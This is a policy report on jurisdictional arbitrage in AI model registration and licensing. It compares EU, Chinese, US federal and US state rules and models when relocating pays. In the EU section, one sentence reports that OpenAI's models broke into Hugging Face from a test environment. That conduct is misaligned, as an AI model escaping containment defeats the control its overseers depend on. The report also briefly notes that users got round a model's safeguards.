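# Jurisdictional arbitrage and the registration and licensing of AI models

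## What registration, licensing and jurisdictional arbitrage mean

Jurisdictional arbitrage means arranging where a firm, activity or product is legally based so that lighter rules apply, while the substance of the business stays much the same. Shipowners do this when they choose a flag, and multinational companies do it when they choose where to book their profits. Governments have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that require a developer to report a model to the state, or wait for permission, before releasing it. Whether developers could avoid such rules by choosing another country depends on what each rule requires and which facts about the developer or the model trigger it.

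Shipping offers a clear example of a business spread over several countries. The container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, flew the flag of Panama. According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report* (2023), a Japanese company owned 90 per cent of the ship and a Panamanian company 10 per cent, a Hong Kong firm managed it, all 25 of its crew were Indian, and it was sailing from Malaysia to Rotterdam. Panama had registered the ship and set its minimum crew, while the American Bureau of Shipping, a private society that surveys ships, had issued most of its safety certificates. The Panamanian flag did not prevent other states from acting. British inspectors boarded the ship at Felixstowe in February 2020 and noted three deficiencies. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021* recounts that Egypt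 impounded it in April 2021 and sought compensation.

An AI model can be spread across countries in the same way. A company incorporated in one country might rent a data centre in a second to build its model, run the finished model on a cloud company's servers in a third, and sell subscriptions in a fourth. Knowing the stages a model goes through helps show which country could regulate what.

Training creates the model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. This can take months for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. The final numbers, called weights, are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Deployment means making the model available for use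 through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

Model weights are easy to copy, so the stage at which a rule applies matters a good deal. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early and detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, lists the episode among its examples of how fast AI capabilities spread. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer that publishes weights loses control of them. Refusing permission after that point therefore has little effect.

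### What an authority checks and what it can refuse

People use "registration" and "licensing" loosely, often to mean the same thing. The rules for cars and drivers include an everyday example of each of the main kinds of control.

| Control | Meaning | Example | What the authority checks | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry in an official list, which follows once someone files the required information | A new owner enters a car in the vehicle register | Whether the form is complete | An incomplete filing |
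| Notification | A message telling the authority of an event or a plan | A seller tells the vehicle office that the car has changed hands | Usually nothing at the time | Nothing, though it may investigate later |
| Examination | The authority's own check of whether the substance of an application meets the legal standard | The driving test | The driver's skill | A pass |
| Licensing | A rule that forbids an activity or product until an authority approves it | The driving licence | Whatever conditions the law sets, such as age and a test result | Permission, without which driving is an offence |
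| Certification | A statement by a body, often a private one, that something meets a standard | A garage's certificate that a car is roadworthy | Brakes, lights and tyres, against a published list | The certificate, which matters as much as the law or customers make it matter |
| Mutual recognition | An arrangement by which one country accepts another's approval in place of its own | Driving abroad on a licence from home | Whether the foreign licence is genuine and in date | Only a foreign licence that is invalid or outside the arrangement |

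Real schemes mix registration and licensing, and their names can mislead. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues offer as a precedent, requires most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register". It also puts them through security checks, imposes handling rules and sends inspectors, which makes it closer to licensing than to registration. The important questions about a rule on AI models are whether an official ever examines the model itself and whether that official can refuse approval.

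For frontier models, Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and discussed licensing for the highest-risk work only. A deployment licence resembles the approval of a medicine, since the developer must show that the finished product meets safety standards before selling it. A development licence comes earlier, and refusing one stops the training run. It has fewer precedents, one being the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States before anyone may test them. The case for the earlier licence was partly that models can be stolen before release, and partly that companies use them internally, or with small groups of testers, long before the public sees them. A government could attach either licence to the activity or to the company carrying it out.

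An American licence for model weights would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing regime include free-speech protections either way.

Mutual recognition can give developers a choice of regulator that they did not have before. The European Union's AI Act provides for "sandboxes", programmes in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The European Commission may issue guidelines so that taking part in one member state's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the Union. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that some developers would then apply to whichever sandbox seems least strict. To prevent this, the guidelines would also have to make the sandboxes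 similarly strict.

### Where a rule can attach

In law, a connecting factor is a fact that brings someone under a country's rule, such as a ship's flag or its presence in a port. It is nearly always a stand-in for what legislators care about, which is who creates a danger and who might suffer from it. Officials need something they can verify, such as an address or a sale. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the speed limit as an example of a stand-in. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. A connecting factor that a company can easily change is a poorly chosen stand-in, and it leaves a gap between the rule and its purpose.

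A rule on AI models could attach in five places.

*The developer's incorporation.* A country can regulate companies formed under its law wherever they work, so its rules can cover both training and deployment. But a company can sometimes reincorporate in another country without moving its staff. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer's standard example is a firm that would do best to incorporate in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax.

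A rule based on the training site applies to anyone who trains a model on the country's territory. It applies before the model exists, which makes it a natural basis for a development licence. A large data centre is hard to move, but a developer that rents its computing can train the next model in another country.

A government can put duties on the computing provider, the firm that owns the chips. For example, it can require the provider to report customers whose training runs use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Providers also have practical power over deployment. When the American developer Anthropic had to withdraw two of its Claude models in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

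A rule that applies at the place of sale or use binds anyone who supplies the country's customers, wherever they trained the model. The EU's AI Act works largely in this way. Developers may still argue about where use happens. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a case in which Google, sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, argued that the processing had taken place on remote cloud servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

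Restrictions can also depend on *the nationality of those with access*. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls for every location outside the United States and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), for all foreign persons within it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check its customers' nationalities. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

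American law already had a concept for this, the "deemed export", which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the department's regulations, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A developer cannot avoid such a rule by moving its servers, because the rule depends on the recipient's nationality. Nationality is seldom the only basis for control, though. The order of June 2026 had force because Anthropic was an American company.

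Most of these factors fit an older distinction between origin rules and destination rules. An origin rule applies because of where the producer or the activity is, like a safety code for factories. A destination rule applies because of where someone sells or uses the product, wherever it was made, like a safety standard for toys. Rules based on where a developer is incorporated or trains its model are origin rules, and rules based on the computing provider usually are too. Nationality fits neither label well, because people keep it when they move. This matters for arbitrage because a developer can escape an origin rule by relocating and still keep all its customers, but escaping a destination rule ordinarily means giving up the customers in that jurisdiction.

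### Arbitrage and the things that resemble it

The word "arbitrage" comes from finance, where a trader buys something where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, which pulls the two prices together. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect. The cost of regulation keeps the prices of equivalent transactions apart, so the opportunity persists. When a government closes one route, businesses may also move to another. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, describes how Apple moved a tax arrangement to Jersey after Ireland tightened the rules that Apple had used to shelter billions in profits.

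Pollman also distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits the different treatment of two similar things, often within one country. Uber's classification of its drivers as something other than employees is an example of categorical arbitrage.

Evasion is breaking the law. A developer evades a licensing rule if it trains a model in a country that has the rule and tells the regulator that it trained the model elsewhere. The developer has lied about the connecting factor, whereas in arbitrage that factor really changes. Some conduct is hard to classify as either, and the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for it. Yew and colleagues apply the word to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. Their notion is wider than jurisdictional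 arbitrage because it includes tricks that involve no change of country. It is also narrower, because a firm can choose a lighter regime without defeating the purpose of any law.

A company withdraws when it stops offering its model in a strict country or never builds it there. It avoids the rule but loses the business. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses "regulatory flight" to mean choosing not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. The term covers withdrawal but can easily be mistaken for arbitrage, in which the same work goes ahead elsewhere for the same customers.

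*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A company can win lighter rules with such a warning without moving any servers, so the warning is poor evidence of what the company would do if the rules stayed.

Firms also move for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as cheap electricity, and the definition is harder to apply when motives are mixed. A developer might train its models in a country with cheap hydroelectric power and no licensing rule. The move is arbitrage if the power alone would not have justified it and the lack of a licensing rule made the difference. If the developer would have gone there even had both countries had the same rules, it is not arbitrage, though the home regulator still loses sight of the training run. Outsiders can rarely judge with confidence which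 is the case, and the company has a strong incentive to cite electricity.

Facebook's change of terms in 2018 is an odder case. Shortly before the EU's new privacy law took effect, the company moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office to its American headquarters. It still seems right to call this jurisdictional arbitrage, because the company came under lighter rules by changing the contract while the service stayed the same. One could object that European law had covered these users only by accident, because Facebook had chosen Ireland, a choice Pollman attributes to low corporate tax. But the definition leaves open whether they had any claim to European protection.

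In the hardest cases, a provider appears to have withdrawn from a market. Yew and colleagues imagine a provider that runs all its models outside the EU and passes the results to people there, who then make decisions affecting users inside the EU. The AI would formally have left the European market, but the business would continue. If this kept the provider outside the AI Act, it would be arbitrage. But the Act's preamble extends the law to foreign providers whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", and a court might decide that having people make the final decisions makes no difference. The provider would then have been breaking the law from the start, and nobody, perhaps not even the provider, would have known until the ruling.

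## What current AI rules require and whom they reach

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had laws for developers of large AI models, and the US federal government had a review that it called voluntary. Most of these rules require developers to write documents, publish them or send them to an authority, and very few require developers to wait for permission. The EU and China both apply their rules based on the market where people use the model, so a developer has little to gain by moving.

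### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the Union market. This means supplying the model there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 2, which covers providers both inside and outside the Union.

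A Californian company that sells model access to customers in Paris therefore comes under the Act. A company that trains a model in Paris and sells it only in Asia does not have these duties, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, when their output is used in the Union. This clause might cover the offshore provider that Yew and colleagues imagined. The duties for models have no such clause, so that provider might have duties for its product but not for the model inside it.

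The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers the provider must consider, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

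A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. If it does, the provider still has the heavier duties, but the release is not stopped. This is notification in the sense set out earlier, because no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before they place a model on the market, unless the model is open-weight and poses no systemic risk. The representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. It keeps the documents and answers the Commission's questions, but its appointment does not give officials access to the provider's assets. If a foreign company refused to pay a fine and had nothing in Europe to seize, the Commission's main leverage would be its power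 to keep the company's models off the EU market.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers of the Commission's AI Office: it can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what they tested.

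The same regulation gives the Commission its closest equivalent to refusing a licence. Even before opening a case, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike under a licensing system, a new model can go on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

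The AI Office has started enforcement by requesting information from model providers. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and drafted their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

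It is less clear how much the EU AI Office can check by itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

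The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, which limits arbitrage inside the Union because the company cannot choose among 27 national supervisors. National authorities still supervise most other systems, and they are unevenly prepared. Only eight member states had told the Commission of their central contact point by March 2026, according to 高. The amendment also allows a Union-level sandbox for the systems that the AI Office supervises and requires the Commission to set common principles for the national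 sandboxes. This partly addresses the worry that developers would apply to the national sandbox with the loosest rules.

### China

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers ordinary public chatbots.

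For the assessment, under a 2024 technical standard, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and infringement of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the service itself and ask for changes before the file goes to the national office. An application that merely calls a model already on file goes through a lighter local registration.

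Chinese law calls the main procedure a filing, but by this report's definitions it is in effect a licence. Officials examine the substance of each filing, and a company cannot lawfully launch its service to the public until the filing is complete. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the procedure, and the total has grown since. A company that ignores the rule risks a warning, an order to suspend the service, and fines under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

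The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so research, a company's internal tools and chatbots that a Chinese company offers only abroad need no filing. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying, the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it. The effect on a company's choice of location is the same as in Europe. A company that moves its developer out of China must still comply to serve the Chinese public, and a developer inside China can serve foreigners without this approval.

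### The United States

No federal statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model. There is an executive order, which the president can issue and withdraw without Congress. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dates from 2 June 2026 and deals mainly with cybersecurity. It directed officials to build a classified test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

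Under the order, developers may ask whether a model is covered and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public sees it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for not taking part and uses no connecting factor to determine which developers it reaches, so any developer, American or foreign, could in principle take part or decline.

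The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if 30 days prove too short. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August. It exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot judge much else about it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

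By then the government had shown that it could stop a model without the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software weaknesses without human help, and limited access to a few dozen companies and the US government. In June it released Fable 5, essentially the same model with safeguards added, to the public. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5 and worked with them to reduce the risks. Reports then appeared that users could get round the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals and gave it 90 minutes to comply.

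Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the department let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The US government had previously used export controls mainly on chips and computing, and HSF Kramer describes this as their first use to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If it does, it could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would make such an order much easier for the government to issue.

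An export control of this kind applies to the exporter, the product and the recipient. It would be much harder to apply to a foreign company that trained a model abroad without American technology.

Days later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company wrote that it was "starting with a limited preview" at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". News came on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general launch.

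### Whether the American review is a licence

The administration calls its review voluntary, and the text of the order supports that description. No law requires developers to show officials a model before releasing it or to apply for permission. Officials had considered a stricter rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had spoken of releasing models only after developers had "proven" them safe. The June order dropped that condition.

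*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the fullest case for the opposing view, that the government licenses models in practice. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now decides which models need review, influences who sees them early, and has shown what it can do to a company that displeases it. When officials then asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, OpenAI did so and waited for their agreement. In the paper's view, the export order of 12 June worked as a threat to every later developer, so the absence of a formal duty matters little. HSF Kramer also doubts that the review is truly voluntary, because a company that declines risks a sudden export order.

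The think tank is a critic of the administration, and part of its complaint is about this president's record rather than the arrangement itself. It wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Still, the events it cites are hard to dismiss, because a company that postpones a launch at the government's request, and launches widely once the government agrees, has acted as if it needed permission.

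Yet "licence" is a poor description of the Anthropic case. A licence protects its holder, since a company that meets the published conditions may go ahead and can usually challenge a withdrawal. Anthropic had shown officials its model in advance and was still stopped, under unpublished conditions. The government's power is closer to an unwritten veto over a few American companies. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on those companies but makes the system sound more orderly than it is.

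The distinction also matters for arbitrage. If a rule has a published trigger, such as the place of training, developers have an incentive to arrange their business to avoid it. An informal request has no such trigger, so a company with large American interests cannot avoid the pressure by moving its training run abroad. A company with no American interests can ignore the request.

### California, New York and Illinois

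State legislatures have regulated frontier AI in the absence of a comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The European duties cover internal use only indirectly.

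California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state official can refuse a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for officials to check, because companies know most about the risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it combined an origin rule with a destination rule. Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, also requires an evaluation by an outside party, which California and New York considered and dropped. CSIS found that the strictest state bills have failed while the more modest ones have become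 law. California's governor vetoed the strictest, S.B. 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on computing providers too.

California's law is unusual in defining a developer by what it has trained and how much it earns, with no mention of where it is based. In practice, the law's reach depends on whether Californian courts have jurisdiction over the company. They plainly do for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco, but this is less settled for a large foreign developer that sells to Californians. An American company that moved from California to Texas would probably still do enough business in California for the law to apply.

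The future of these laws is also uncertain because the White House wants a light federal law to override them and has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Proposals

Several proposals would go further. The Congressional Research Service reports that the AI Civil Rights Act would require testing of some AI models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's powers over them. A Senate draft would let the government block models.

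A law that lets officials block a model is a licensing law only if the developer must wait for approval before release. If the developer may release the model unless officials object, the law resembles the European Commission's emergency power. An overworked agency delays models under a licensing law but lets most through under the other kind. Bills can use much the same words for both. A licensing law gives developers more reason to look for another country, since it delays even safe models.

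Some of the demand for such a power comes from the industry. Shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). HSF Kramer reports that Amodei called for more government regulation to block the unsafe public deployment of powerful frontier models.

A government can enforce a rule on deployment by closing its market to developers who break it, as the EU and China can. A ban on a training run applies before anything is sold, so it would have to be an origin rule, based on where the developer is incorporated, where its computers are or who supplies its chips. Such a ban could address dangers that arise before release, which the European and Chinese rules largely miss, but developers could avoid it more easily than a deployment rule unless other countries adopted something similar.

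The table groups current regimes by what brings a developer under them. Only China's filing requirement makes every covered developer wait for an official decision before release.

| Connecting factor | Regime | What the developer must do | Who can refuse or stop a model | Penalty | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a model on the market | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Keep documents; notify the Commission of systemic risk; appoint a representative if based abroad | Nobody in advance; the Commission can keep a model off the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
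| Offering a service to the public in the country | China's Interim Measures | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warning, suspension, fines under other laws | Yes, in effect |
| Exporter, product, and recipient's location or nationality | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June 2026 | Cut off foreign users until the government allows access | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | Yes, for two named models and for 18 days |
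| Size of training run and company revenue, with a link to the state | Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; in Illinois, have an outside evaluation | Nobody | Civil fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | No |
| None: the developer chooses | US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer access for up to 30 days | Nobody under the order | None | No, though critics call it one in practice |

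## When it pays a developer to choose another country

Whether a developer would gain by leaving a country with a strict AI rule depends on what the rule costs it, how much of the rule follows it and what the move puts at risk. A simple formula sets these against each other:

Gain from moving = S(1 − a) − R − pL

Moving to another country pays if (1 − a)S − R − pL is above zero. Here S is what the rule costs the developer over some period, say five years, including the profit it loses to delay, and a is the share of that cost it still bears after moving. R is the cost of the move, p is the chance that the old country shuts the developer out of its market because of the move, and L is what that market is worth to the developer over the same period.

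Here a is the share of a rule's burden that a developer still bears after moving abroad. A pure origin rule applies only to developers based in the country, so a is 0. A destination rule applies to any developer that sells in the country, so a is close to 1 for one that moves away but keeps selling there. Inspecting foreign ships in port raises a in the same way, because ships registered elsewhere must still meet the standards the port country enforces.

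The table works through three cases with invented numbers: S is $700 million, R is $300 million and L is $5 billion.

| Type of rule | a | p | Cost avoided, S(1 − a) | Cost of moving, R | Expected loss of market, pL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin rule, angry home government | 0 | 0.10 | $700m | $300m | $500m | −$100m |
| Origin rule, relaxed home government | 0 | 0.02 | $700m | $300m | $100m | +$300m |
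| Near-complete destination rule | 0.9 | 0.02 | $70m | $300m | $100m | −$330m |

The two origin-rule cases differ only in p, and moving breaks even when p is 8 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of political retaliation that precisely, so two sensible managers could disagree about whether to leave under the same origin rule. The decision under the destination rule is much less sensitive to p. The developer would lose $230 million by moving even if there were no risk of exclusion, and with p at 0.02 the rule would have to cost more than $4 billion before the move paid.

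If the period is ten years instead of five, S and L both double, but the developer still pays R only once. The first case changes from a loss of $100 million to a gain of $100 million, while the third gets slightly worse. A company that expects to train many models under an origin rule therefore has more reason to move than one planning a single release.

In Europe both a and L are large, and if a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can keep its models off the market wherever it is based.

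The formula has no term for politics, staff or reputation. The new host may change its policy. The United States had no licensing law in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and a developer that had moved there for light regulation would have been just as exposed. Senior researchers may resign rather than relocate, and they are hard to replace. A hospital or bank may avoid a supplier that moved abroad to escape a safety review, and some customers would pay more for a model that had passed one. A developer could include some of this in R, but only by guessing. Governments do not know R either, which is why a company can threaten to leave even when leaving would lose it money.

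### The race to the bottom

When many firms make this calculation, governments may start to respond. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, firms can move between jurisdictions and take the rules into account when they choose one. Governments want the taxes, fees or jobs that firms bring, so, according to the argument, they compete by loosening their rules, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen alone.

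Economists and lawyers have tested the argument most thoroughly on company law in the United States. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) explains that an American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business. That state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders wherever it operates. In the formula, a is 0 and R is little more than legal fees and a shareholder vote, so the argument should hold here if it holds anywhere.

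Companies can move. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* lists twelve public companies, each worth more than $250 million, that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The largest was Dell, worth about $258 billion.

Firms also respond to the rules when they choose where to incorporate, though they often choose the stricter ones. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2020) models the choices firms made between 1995 and 2013. Most firms disliked laws that shield managers, such as limits on officers' liability, and Nevada's growth came from the small firms that liked them. Delaware, which has long dominated the market, would have lost business by copying Nevada. One explanation is that investors pay more for shares in a company whose managers have committed to stricter law.

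Delaware's share of companies newly listed on the stock market fell from over 80 per cent in 2022–2024 to just under 62 per cent in 2025, according to data reported in *DExit* (2026), while Nevada took nearly 17 per cent. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) still describe talk of an exodus as overdone, since Delaware gains far more incorporations than it loses. Their claim that the "vast majority" of newly public companies choose Delaware fits 2022–2024 better than 2025.

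*The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) argued that no state except Delaware stood to earn much from incorporations or made a serious effort to attract them. Texas now makes that effort. It opened a statewide business court in September 2024 and has been revising its company law to attract firms (*Is "DExit" real?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Foreign countries compete too. *Are Foreign Countries Delaware's Real Competition?* (California Corporate & Securities Law) quotes the legal scholar William Moon's 2019 finding that foreign countries had more than twice as many of these companies as Nevada.

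Some states have also loosened their company laws. Nevada lets companies excuse directors from liability for breaching their duty of loyalty, which most other states forbid, according to ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Catching Up on DExit* reports that Texas now lets a public company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent of its stock, before they can sue on its behalf. Delaware followed after a judge there struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla and companies began to reconsider incorporating in the state. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* presents Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which gave companies more protection in deals with their controlling shareholders, as a response to that concern.

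All four steps have happened in company law, although the last took decades and went less far than the argument predicts. The result seems to depend on who makes the choice. When outside investors set the price of a firm's shares, founders who choose lax law get less for theirs. That pressure is weaker when one person already controls the votes, as Michael Dell did with 78 per cent when Dell moved its incorporation to Texas.

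The Delaware evidence on company law is less reassuring for AI rules, which mostly protect outsiders. Victims of a cyberattack, for example, own no shares in the developer and cannot penalize it for choosing a lax country. Pollution is a closer comparison, because the people downwind have no say in where a factory's owner invests.

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that dirty industry moves to countries with weak environmental rules. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little sign that such rules had greatly harmed the country's manufacturers. Later work found a real but limited effect. In 2008 Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico and found that net imports grew most in the industries where pollution control costs had risen most. Pollution control is a small part of most manufacturers' total costs, and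 a steelworks is expensive to move, so S is small and R is large in the formula.

A licence that delayed a model for several months could cost a frontier developer far more, relative to its other costs, than scrubbers cost a typical factory. If the developer rents its computing, R may also be smaller. The pollution studies are therefore weak evidence that AI developers would stay put under an origin rule. They provide little evidence about destination rules, since a factory that moves abroad usually escapes the old country's smoke limits and can still sell its goods there.

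### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. California set tighter limits than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them because they needed Californian buyers, and other states later adopted the same limits. Firms that have already paid to meet a strict standard have a reason to want it elsewhere, so that their rivals have to pay too.

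The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules to other countries. It is de facto when companies choose to sell their EU-compliant product elsewhere, and de jure when other governments copy the EU's law. Bradford set five conditions for the de facto form: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict rules, customers or activities that cannot easily leave, and a product that is too costly to make in two versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) extended these conditions and applied them to the first draft of the AI Act.

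Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market, using spending, software sales and GDP as rough guides. Few big developers would give up a market of that size to avoid documentation requirements.

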